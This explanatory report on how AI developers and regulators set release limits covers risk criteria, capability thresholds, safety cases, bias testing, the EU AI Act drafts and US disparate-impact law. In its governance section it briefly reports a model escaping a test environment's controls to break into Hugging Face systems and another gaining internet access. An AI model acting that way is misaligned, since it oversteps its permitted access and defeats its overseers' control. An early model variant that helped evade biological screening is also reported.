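Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that removing an entrenched advantage can justify a loss to the group that has it, as when a college cuts funding for men's sports to a level it can afford for both sexes. They think this reasoning usually fails for goods such as accurate cancer screening, because finding one patient's cancer does not stop a doctor from finding another's.

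Past injustice is therefore a good reason to spend more on fixing the minority-language version, and perhaps to give extra weight to harms to minority-language speakers, but not to withhold Y, which makes them safer. To justify Y over X by extra weight alone, the company would have to count an injury to a majority user as less than a sixth of an injury to a minority user, which would be hard to defend to the majority user's family.

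### What the company would have to measure

| Rule | What the company must measure |
|---|---|
| Least total harm | Harms among all users, with and without a release |
| Priority to the worst-off | Each group's risk, and how well off its members are in other ways |
| Strict equality | The gap between the groups' risks |
| No group worse off | Each group's risk before and after release |
| Minimum level | Each group's risk, including the risk without a release |
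| Complaints judged by chances beforehand | Each person's risk, as far as affordable tests can predict it |
| Complaints judged by the harm that results | The number and severity of harms, what people lose without the system, and how far compensation can repair the harm |

The rules that protect small groups are the hardest to apply. A trial would need at least 60,000 minority users with the chatbot and another 60,000 without it to distinguish a risk of 14 per 10,000 from a risk of 10 per 10,000 by the usual statistical standard, and the minority doesn't have that many people. About 24,000 users from all groups in each arm of the trial could be enough to show that X halves the average risk. In practice, the company would have to count something more common than serious harm, such as dangerous answers in each language, and estimate how often those answers lead to an injury.

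## How developers decide whether to release a model

The company can count dangerous answers in each language to learn how its chatbot treats each group, but it also needs a rule for how many are too many. This rule, called a *risk acceptance criterion*, states how much risk is tolerable. The company sets it before testing because, after seeing the results, it could always pick a limit that its model passes.

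A release standard needs more than a limit. Whoever writes it also has to name the harm, choose how to measure it, leave a safety margin for errors, decide what counts as evidence, and give someone the power to block a release, all of which some older industries settled long ago.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the probability in US aviation of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A government agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets this limit, not the companies that build the planes.

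A manufacturer can't check the figure with test flights, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. It has to calculate the risk from the ways a plane can fail. Suppose a plane crashes only if two control systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in one hour out of ten billion, which is a tenth of the limit. But if one in a thousand failures of the first system also disables the second, perhaps because they share a cable, the risk is about one in 100 million, or ten times the limit. The calculation is therefore unreliable unless the engineers know how the systems affect each other.

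The UK sets two limits on the risk of death from nuclear power. A yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Suppose a plant's risk is 1 in 50,000. If a cheap valve would halve it, the operator has to fit the valve, even though the plant already meets the upper limit. If the only remaining improvement is enormously expensive and would barely reduce the risk, the operator can leave it out.

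A chatbot developer who followed this principle could not stop improving the minority-language version just because it had passed the upper limit.

### Ability as a stand-in for risk

Developers of the most capable AI models mostly use *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability that trigger safeguards or block release. They rarely state limits as probabilities of harm. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, a model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with what the novice could do using the tools of 2021. OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law.

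Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests that approximate a dangerous ability. A weak result can help show that the model has not reached a threshold for that ability, but a strong result doesn't prove that it has, so OpenAI also considers other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. This is a kind of safety margin, though less exact than a factor of ten in a calculated failure rate.

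Crossing a threshold does not always stop a release. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Meta used some thresholds as points at which to halt development or withhold a model, while Anthropic and OpenAI use theirs to require stronger safeguards at each level. Under the 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized".

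In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model was the first to reach "Critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI also rated the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI released that model to the public in November.

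A model's ability is also an imperfect guide to risk. Suppose 200 criminal gangs a year ask a model to help with attacks they could not otherwise carry out. With its help, one in ten would succeed, but safeguards stop nine in ten of those, leaving two extra attacks a year. If the number of gangs rises to 2,000, there will be 20 extra attacks, although the model's ability has not changed. Ziosi and colleagues criticise capability thresholds for neglecting outside factors like this.

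*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 companies' safety policies with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure severity.

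These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The researchers also took their criteria from a framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped propose. Still, vague wording is a weakness under any criteria, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept a promise that contains nothing measurable.

### Choosing a baseline

Another common measure is *marginal risk*, the risk a system adds relative to a chosen baseline. This measure is reasonable because a chatbot that repeats information found in library books may add little danger. But Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines, including human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models.

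The choice can decide the result. In the medical example, version X exposes each minority-language user to a risk of 14 in 10,000. Suppose a rival's chatbot has the same risk, and the company's previous version was slightly worse:

| Baseline | Minority's risk per 10,000 under the baseline | Marginal risk of X per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 10 | +4 |
| A rival's chatbot | 14 | 0 |
| The company's previous version | 16 | −2 |

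X's average marginal risk across all users is negative, even compared with having no chatbot, so reporting only the average would hide the extra injuries in the minority.

A moving baseline can also let risk build up. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last one on the market, the tenth release after today's model could be about 2.6 times as risky, even though each step looks small. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's tools of 2021, prevents this. European transport regulators have a principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art, so their baseline also moves, but it becomes stricter as the state of the art improves.

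OpenAI has also allowed itself to consider what competitors have released. Fortune (2025) reported that the company might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

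The competitor baseline is reasonably defensible when the danger is a weapon, because withholding one more model prevents little harm if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. The argument is much weaker for discrimination. A second biased hiring model harms applicants whom the first never assessed, and an applicant rejected by every employer for the same bad reason is worse off than one rejected by a single employer.

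### Arguments for safety

Developers can also write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues describe three usual kinds of argument: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Each needs different evidence. Capability tests support the first argument, but they provide little evidence about whether safeguards would hold against a determined attacker.

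According to Ziosi and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind adopted safety cases for some risks in their 2025 policies. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for the company's training runs. OpenAI accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new abilities emerge in complex ways.

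One difficulty is that a safety case covers only the dangers its writers thought of. An aircraft engineer can list most of the ways a control system fails, but nobody has a comparable list for a language model, so a tidy argument could reassure people more than it should. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology.

For a single harm in a narrow use, however, a safety case could be fairly straightforward. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot gives dangerous answers to fewer than 1 in 1,000 medical questions in a particular language. If it grades 3,000 answers to randomly chosen questions and finds no dangerous ones, it can make the claim with 95% confidence. Covering twenty languages would mean grading 60,000 answers, which is a lot of work but feasible for a large developer. The result could be misleading if the questions don't resemble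 those that patients ask, or if the graders don't know the language well enough to spot mistakes.

### Who can say no

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The people who decide whether the model is safe enough also run the business that would sell it. Boeing's managers face similar pressures, but they don't set the limit for catastrophic failures.

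At most companies the arrangement was less clear. Stelling and colleagues found it uncertain who had the final decision or a veto, and many companies wrote only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. More than half of the companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a role like an executive risk officer's in detail. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an AI evaluation organisation, lists conditions for halting development among the elements companies' policies share, but outsiders have a hard time telling who would have to act when those conditions are met.

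OpenAI tightened its process during 2026. In July, one of its models escaped the controls on a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI linked its pace of development to this incident and to early evidence about Astra's abilities.

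OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how a model moves from research to staff use and then to customers. Each move first requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may halt training or withhold the model. It had already stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access.

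A developer can stop a release when it wants to, even at considerable cost. Letting staff use a model before customers do may reveal dangerous behaviour early. It is less likely to reveal unequal treatment, because OpenAI's employees probably include few people who have little schooling or who would write to the model in Zulu.

Outsiders also have some influence. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an early variant that ran without the separate filters and rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of biological orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused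 throughout.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI also invites four outside organisations to examine alignment (whether a model behaves as intended), safeguards and monitoring on its premises. OpenAI takes advice from outside experts but makes the decisions itself. It promises to document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. It also promises to publish a log of important changes to its governance framework, which would make it harder to weaken a commitment quietly.

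### Bias results without a limit

Developers report many of their tests in *system cards*, documents that accompany a new model and describe its abilities, risks and safeguards. The table of contents in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on harmful requests, health, invented facts and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. No heading in these sections mentions bias, though results on bias could appear under a broader one. One heading covers tests of how the model responds to a particular group, users under 18.

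OpenAI does have a bias test, the one it ran on the GPT-5.6 models with users called Brian and Ashley. Compared with the aviation limit and with OpenAI's own rule on biological weapons, however, the test lacks several parts of a release standard:

| Part of the standard | US aviation | OpenAI on biological weapons | OpenAI on stereotypes about sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A plane can't fly on and land safely | A novice gets help making a known threat | Replies reflect harmful stereotypes |
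| Measure | Probability per flight-hour | Tier of ability | Estimated rate in normal use |
| Limit | One in a billion | Acceptable remaining risk, without a public figure | None in the governance framework |
| Safety margin | Room between the calculated risk and the limit | May assume a threshold is crossed if unable to rule it out | None in the governance framework |
| Evidence | Calculations from known failures | Tests, experts and outside evaluators | More than 600 prompts, rated by an older model |
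| Who can refuse | The FAA | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI's leadership, with no rule for when |

The governance framework has four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons that could cause mass casualties, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. The tracked categories in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) are biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Neither list includes discrimination, so a bad result on bias could not have blocked a release by crossing a threshold in any of these categories, even if the rate of stereotyped replies had risen tenfold.

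OpenAI's leaders could still have held the model back, since nothing in the framework requires them to release it. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people for six months over biased output, but only after release and under heavy public criticism. Such criticism is a poor substitute for a limit, since a group with less access to the press might have waited longer for Google to act.

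The same gap probably exists elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' policies concentrate on predefined categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and that most scored near zero on looking for dangers outside those categories. Companies can reasonably set stricter limits for weapons, because a single successful attack could kill thousands of people, but that doesn't justify having no limits for other harms.

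### Why harms to groups fit thresholds badly

OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Discrimination rarely causes harm in a single incident. Suppose a medical chatbot gives bad advice in a minority language and 60 people die over a year, each after a separate conversation. The total is more than 50, but no single incident killed more than one person. The victims' families may never learn about each other, and a doctor who sees one patient has no reason to suspect a pattern.

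The harm also depends on how people use the model. This is also true of weapons risks, but a developer can assess those by asking what the most dangerous user could achieve. The same test would rule out every capable language model on grounds of discrimination, because a racist employer can always tell it to reject applicants from one group. A useful limit has to cover ordinary uses, such as ranking job applications without such an instruction. The developer can test some of these uses before release but won't know how common each will be.

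More capable models aren't reliably more biased. Clarke and Shen found no significant link between a model's size and its fairness in court cases. Capability thresholds work, to the extent they do, because a model that can't write an exploit can't help with an attack that needs one. That reasoning doesn't apply to bias, because a model needs no unusual ability to treat two applicants differently.

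Developers also have to decide how to combine harms to groups with other risks. Under one approach that Ziosi and colleagues describe, a risk may be acceptable if the developer achieves an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Version X would pass easily, because it spares 540 people in the majority and harms 40 more in the minority. A weighted sum has the same weakness unless the minority's harms get a very large weight. Combining discrimination with the risk of a cyberattack is harder still, because there is no agreed way to weigh an insulting refusal against a day without electricity.

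A developer can instead set a separate limit for each risk and block the release if the model exceeds any of them. This avoids having to decide how much of one risk offsets another, but running many tests produces false alarms. If a developer checks 100 combinations of language and use, and each test wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time, a safe model will fail about five tests by chance. Repeating the failed tests on new questions would reduce the expected number of false alarms to 0.25, assuming that the errors are independent. That seems manageable, and it requires much less testing than running every test twice.

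### Whether discrimination can have a limit

Some researchers think such limits are feasible. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Raman and others to model how harms arise and set thresholds for toxicity, deception, discrimination and socioeconomic harm. To set a minimum level of safety for every language group, the developer of the medical chatbot could forbid release in any language where more than 2 in 1,000 answers are dangerous. As a safety margin, it could require test results showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000.

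Despite a limit like this, the developer could still release the chatbot with medical answers switched off in the languages where it fails. Speakers of those languages would then lose whatever medical help it gives, so the developer should also estimate how much that loss would harm them.

In a 2025 work, Karen Yeung doubts that developers can easily translate harms to fundamental rights into the language of risk management. Even broad ratings such as "low" or "high" may be hard to justify. Her doubt is understandable because the right not to suffer discrimination belongs to each person. A rule that tolerates discriminatory refusals for 1% of users sounds like permission to discriminate against them, and a low average rate of discrimination doesn't remedy the harm to someone who has lost a job because of their race.

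The aviation limit is a partial answer. Engineers use the one-in-a-billion limit to decide when they have done enough to begin flying. It does not permit anyone to crash a plane, and the airline still owes victims' families an explanation and compensation if one crashes. A limit on discriminatory errors could work the same way, with people keeping their right to complain about each error.

The reply is less convincing when people disagree about whether an error occurred. Engineers agree on what a crash is, but the rating studies found that judgments of the same output differed between women and men, or between people from different countries. Limits therefore suit dangerous drug doses and needless refusals better than offensive jokes. When people disagree about values, more precise measurement will not determine the limit, and proposals to set limits with public input become more relevant.

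OpenAI's treatment of manipulation suggests that being hard to measure is not enough reason to leave a harm out of a framework. The company lists harmful manipulation among its four categories, although it describes its approach as exploratory and has no developed tiers for it. For now, it relies mainly on safeguards such as monitoring after release. A developer could do at least as much for discrimination by naming it in its framework, checking for it regularly by language and other traits, and giving someone the authority to withdraw a feature when the checks find a problem.

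## What laws and technical standards require on bias

Even if a developer's release framework doesn't cover discrimination, the developer must obey the law wherever people use its systems. In the European Union, companies that sell AI for hiring or lending will have to check it for bias before putting it on the market. US law has long judged employers partly by the results of their hiring methods, whether or not they use AI. The two approaches differ most in who decides how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

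### What the AI Act asks for

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, came into force in August 2024. Its duties on bias apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as employment, credit, education and welfare, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The central provision, Article 10, covers data. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as amended in 2026, a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must examine its data for biases that are likely to endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It must then take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also suit the place where customers will use the system and be "sufficiently representative" of the people they will use it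 on.

Article 10 specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs. For example, a policing tool might send more patrols to one district, where the police then make more arrests. If the maker retrains the tool on those arrests, it will rate the district as even more dangerous.

The article doesn't name a fairness measure or a largest acceptable gap. It doesn't apply to a chatbot that a developer releases for general use. If a recruitment company builds a CV-screening tool on top of that chatbot, the company must meet the article's requirements. The EU therefore regulates bias mostly at deployment. Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

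In July 2026, the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, which it had planned to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The official reasons for the delay include late technical standards and national governments' slow progress in setting up the bodies that will check compliance.

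Older systems get more time. The duties will apply to a hiring tool first sold in November 2027 only if the company later changes its design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private company might hesitate to redesign a biased tool, because a significant redesign would bring in all the new duties. Ordinary discrimination law applies to the employer throughout.

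To compare error rates between ethnic groups, a company has to know people's ethnicity, which EU data protection law usually stops it from processing. Providers can already prepare by using an exception for detecting and correcting bias (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 4a AI Act*). It applies only if the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The 2026 amendments extended the exception, which had covered only providers of high-risk systems, to companies that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models.

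Nobody has turned "strictly necessary" into a technical test. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport explained in 2025 that the working group he leads had not tried because the exception is a permission, not a requirement, and because the committee had little earlier work to draw on. He said help would be welcome.

### How a standard gets legal force

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, to work out the technical detail of the Act. Their members are national standards bodies from across Europe, and experts from companies, universities and other organisations write the drafts. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume the company meets the legal duties the standard covers unless they find evidence that it doesn't. A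 company may choose not to follow the standard, but then it has to show compliance in another way.

The first AI Act standard appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning the internal procedures a provider needs. The draft had failed its first vote in January and received 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

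The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft, so the final text may differ from what follows. The draft went out for public comment in October 2026. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN, dates the draft's German edition to November.

### The draft standard on bias

*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) gives the best public account of the draft. Its example is an imaginary hiring tool whose applicants wear either blue or red shoes. Employers have discriminated against people in red shoes in the past. A hundred people from each group apply, and 50 of those in blue shoes and 20 of those in red shoes are qualified.

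The provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from the categories in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. These include sex, ethnic origin, language, religion, disability, age and political opinion.

Next, the provider chooses a measure for each risk and justifies the choice. Suppose it wants equal error rates, and the tool finds 80% of qualified applicants in each group while wrongly recommending 10% of the unqualified:

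| | Blue shoes | Red shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and recommended | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified but recommended | 5 | 8 |
| Recommended in total | 45 | 24 |
| Share of recommended applicants who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The tool passes the test on error rates but fails on two other measures, because it recommends far fewer people in red shoes and its recommendations of them are less reliable. The drafters accept that a provider can't optimise all the measures at once, as the theorems on conflicting measures imply. They leave the provider to explain why error rates matter most for this tool.

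The provider then fixes its tolerances before testing. Napolitano reports that the provider bears the burden of proof in these tests and has to show that the system is acceptable. This could decide whether a tool passes. Suppose the provider allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points between groups in the share of qualified applicants the tool finds. It tests 500 qualified people who wear blue shoes and 500 who wear red, and the tool finds 80% of the blue group and 78% of the red. The 2-point gap could easily be chance, so the tool would pass if it were presumed fair until shown otherwise. But the true gap could also be as large as 6 points at the usual 95% confidence, so the provider hasn't shown that the tool is within its tolerance.

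With 1,500 qualified people from each group and the same results, the upper estimate falls to about 4.4 points and the tool passes. To find them, the provider would need about 3,000 applicants in blue shoes and 7,500 in red. The burden of proof protects small groups from careless testing, but it makes testing most expensive for them. A provider could avoid much of the cost by setting a tolerance of 10 points, if it can justify that.

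Finally, the provider records its choices in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation. The provider must test the data and the system's output, but testing what happens afterwards is only recommended, so it might never find out if managers ignore the tool's recommendations of people in red shoes.

The draft's scope may leave another gap. DIN describes it as including bias that the provider and the company using the system have themselves specified as unwanted. An employer that deliberately asks for a tool that penalises career breaks, which puts many mothers at a disadvantage, might argue that the standard doesn't cover a preference it asked for. A court could still find the practice discriminatory.

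### Who sees the choices, and who should make them

The bias profile goes to the authorities, not to the public. A rejected applicant has some rights to an explanation, but no right to know in advance which measure of fairness the provider chose or how large a gap between groups it tolerates. Napolitano objects that people cannot contest these choices without seeing them.

Her main example is Facebook's system for delivering job advertisements. The case began when Global Witness, an outside campaign group, investigated the system and found that in France it showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women only 6% of the time, although the employers had not targeted either sex. The Dutch human rights institute and the French equality regulator both judged the system discriminatory in 2025. Meta rejected the French finding. It had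 argued that it simply shows advertisements to the people most interested in them, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine.

The 2026 amendments partly address this objection. Public bodies that enforce the right to non-discrimination may obtain documents created under the Act through the market supervisor when they need them for their work. An equality regulator could ask for a hiring tool's bias profile, but it would still need a reason to suspect that tool rather than the many others on sale. A short public summary of each profile would help the regulator and everyone else decide which tools to examine first.

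Napolitano's second objection is that most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems, without an outside audit. A provider can also conclude that its system isn't high-risk, in which case it must document the reasons and register the system in an EU database. Self-assessment is common in European product law, and it works tolerably when a failure is obvious, such as a toaster catching fire. Bias is harder to notice, because an applicant rejected by a biased tool usually sees only the rejection email.

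Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, question whether standards bodies should decide what bias means. Lawmakers left the definition open and passed the question to these organisations, whose expertise is mainly technical. The organisations lack the legitimacy to settle it themselves, but they may never finish if they wait for everybody with an interest to agree. Davis and Schmidt also warn that a standard could be too vague to help, or too rigid for the variety of systems and values it has to cover.

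prEN 18283 seems to avoid this dilemma by leaving the choice of measure to each provider. This suits the variety of uses and spares a technical committee from deciding what fairness means. But a company has even less claim than a standards body to decide what applicants are owed, and it has a financial interest in the answer. The main safeguard is the company's written justification, and its value depends largely on whether someone with the power to reject it reads it.

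According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), anyone in a member country may comment on a draft standard during the public enquiry, even without belonging to the national standards body. Before that, the drafts are confidential. ETUC also reported that in October 2025, to save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft could be published after a favourable enquiry vote, without the usual final vote, and asked for small groups of already active experts to finish the texts. Delay is a problem too, since the late standards helped to push back the law itself. But these measures favour people who were already involved, and a charity for disabled jobseekers is less likely to be among them than a large software company.

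### Acceptable risk

A companion draft, prEN 18228, covers risk management more broadly, including risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The provider must also set criteria for the overall risk that remains after it has dealt with each risk separately. This matters for groups because several risks that are tolerable separately may all fall on the same people. The draft's guidance on setting criteria for fundamental rights is in an "informative" annex, so providers are not required to follow it.

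In the medical chatbot example, speakers of a minority language face a 14 in 10,000 risk of serious harm. One provider might set its limit at 14 per 10,000 and another at 8. Since the draft fixes no level, both could in principle conform if they had followed the process and could produce evidence for their choices. The first provider would find its limit harder to justify if competing systems were much safer, because providers must take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account. The draft would require both providers to write down a limit, which most developers' voluntary policies don't do for discrimination.

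### A ban on release

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited providers from placing certain AI systems on the market if they can produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. EU lawmakers describe the non-consensual images as abuse that affects women in particular.

The ban covers systems built to produce the banned material. It also covers a general image generator if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, so a single accidental image doesn't make a generator illegal. The safeguards the lawmakers suggest include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse and monitoring for abuse. They judge safeguards partly against best current practice and partly by whether the measures demonstrably reduce the chance of producing the material.

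This release standard covers a harm that falls mainly on one group, and it sets no maximum rate. It is workable because people largely agree on which images are abusive, and blocking them deprives hardly anyone of a legitimate use. A ban on "biased hiring tools" would be harder to apply because people disagree more about which tools are biased, and the ban would block more legitimate uses.

### The four-fifths rule

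Under US law, an employer can discriminate without meaning to if a rule it applies to everyone harms one group more than others without good justification. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*. For example, a minimum height for warehouse staff excludes more women than men, so the employer would have to show that the job requires it.

Federal agencies adopted a rough numerical test for disparate impact in 1978. They divide a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and generally treat a result below four fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of disparate impact. In the hiring example, the tool recommends 24% of applicants in red shoes and 45% of those in blue, which gives a ratio of 0.53, well below the threshold. A tool that met a European provider's chosen standard could therefore look discriminatory in the United States.

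The tool would have to recommend 36 people in red shoes to reach 0.8 without recommending fewer people in blue shoes, although only 20 people in red shoes are qualified. It could instead recommend only 30 people in blue shoes, but it would then pass over at least 20 qualified ones. A low ratio doesn't settle a case, because the employer can still show that its method serves a real need of the job, and the applicants can reply that a less harmful method would serve that need equally well.

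The ratio can mislead in small samples. If an employer hires three of five men and two of five women, the ratio is 0.67, but hiring one more woman would have made the rates equal. The guidelines allow for this, and they also recognize that a smaller gap may count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. A more serious limit is that the ratio covers only people who apply. If Facebook shows a job advertisement for mechanics almost only to men, few women will apply, but the employer can still select both sexes at the same rate.

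### The fight over disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The administration's main argument is that the threat of liability pushes employers to balance their hiring by race, and so to discriminate on purpose. This worry has some basis, since an employer in the red-shoe example who feared a lawsuit might recommend 16 unqualified people rather than defend a ratio of 0.53.

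The Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states replied in September 2026 with *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that a president can't use executive orders to change laws passed by Congress. They also argue that the law forbids only *unjustified* effects, judged by what a particular business or profession needs, and they think disparate impact claims can expose deliberate discrimination that an employer has hidden. The guidance gives one side's position in the dispute and creates no new duties.

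The states seem right that an order to agencies doesn't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, and applicants can sue without an agency's help. But a rejected applicant rarely knows how a hiring tool treated other applicants, so a cutback in federal investigations matters more for AI than for a height requirement that anyone can read.

### Audits in New York and duties in Colorado

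New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that uses one must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates the same kind of ratio as in the four-fifths rule, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.53 and keep using the tool, though it could still be sued under other laws.

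Few employers have published bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that carry a lot of weight in a decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer with embarrassing audit results also has a reason to conclude that its tool isn't covered. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city had found one problem in a review of 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

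Colorado's approach was closer to the EU's. Its 2024 act, as first passed, required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. It also required users to assess a system's impact, but it set no ratio. Legislators then delayed the start from February to June 2026 without agreeing on the act's final contents.

### Fixing a number or fixing a procedure

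| Rule | Who chooses the measure | Who sets the limit | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | Federal agencies | Federal agencies | The employer, and investigators or courts in a dispute |
| New York City's audits | The city | Nobody | The public, if the employer publishes |
| prEN 18283 (draft) | The provider | The provider | The authorities |

A fixed number is easy to check. An applicants' lawyer needs only four counts to calculate the four-fifths ratio, and an employer can't replace it with a measure on which its tool does better. But the same measure has to suit every job, including those where the share of applicants who are qualified really does differ between groups.

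The number also works poorly for other kinds of harm. With version X of the medical chatbot, 99.86% of minority-language users and 99.96% of majority-language users avoid serious harm. The ratio between these shares is 0.999, a near-perfect score, although minority-language users are three and a half times as likely as majority-language users to suffer serious harm.

A procedure can handle such cases because the provider picks a measure that fits the harm, such as dangerous answers per thousand in each language. But a provider can follow every step and still choose a lenient limit. New York shows a similar risk, as employers who decide for themselves whether a duty applies often seem to decide that it doesn't.

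Regulators could combine the two for common uses such as CV screening. They might name two or three measures that every provider has to report, set a default limit for one of them, and accept a larger gap only if the provider publishes a justification. The maker of the shoe-biased tool could then defend the tool's ratio of 0.53 by pointing to its equal error rates, and applicants in red shoes could read and dispute that defence.

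## Limiting release by use, place and user

Regulators could set a default limit for CV screening because everyone knows what a CV-screening tool does. If, as Solaiman claims, no system is safe for everyone everywhere, a developer or regulator could likewise approve each system only for stated uses and groups of people, much as regulators approve a medicine for particular illnesses and ages. The EU's AI Act partly does this by tying its duties on bias to uses such as hiring and lending.

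### One model, three uses

Suppose a model reads both text and pictures. An employer uses it to rank job applications, a clinic uses it to sort photographs of skin marks into urgent and routine cases, and the public talks to it about anything.

| | Job applications | Skin images | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups at risk | Applicants whose name, dialect or career break counts against them | Patients whose skin tone is rare in the training images | No complete list, but teenagers and speakers of less common languages are on it |
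| Harm | A lost job | A late cancer diagnosis | Dangerous advice, insults, needless refusals |
| Measure | Gap in invitations between applications that differ only in the name | Share of cancers missed, by skin tone | Dangerous answers per thousand, by language and age |
| Evidence | Invented pairs of applications, then records of real decisions | Photographs with biopsy results | Graded samples of real conversations, and complaints after release |

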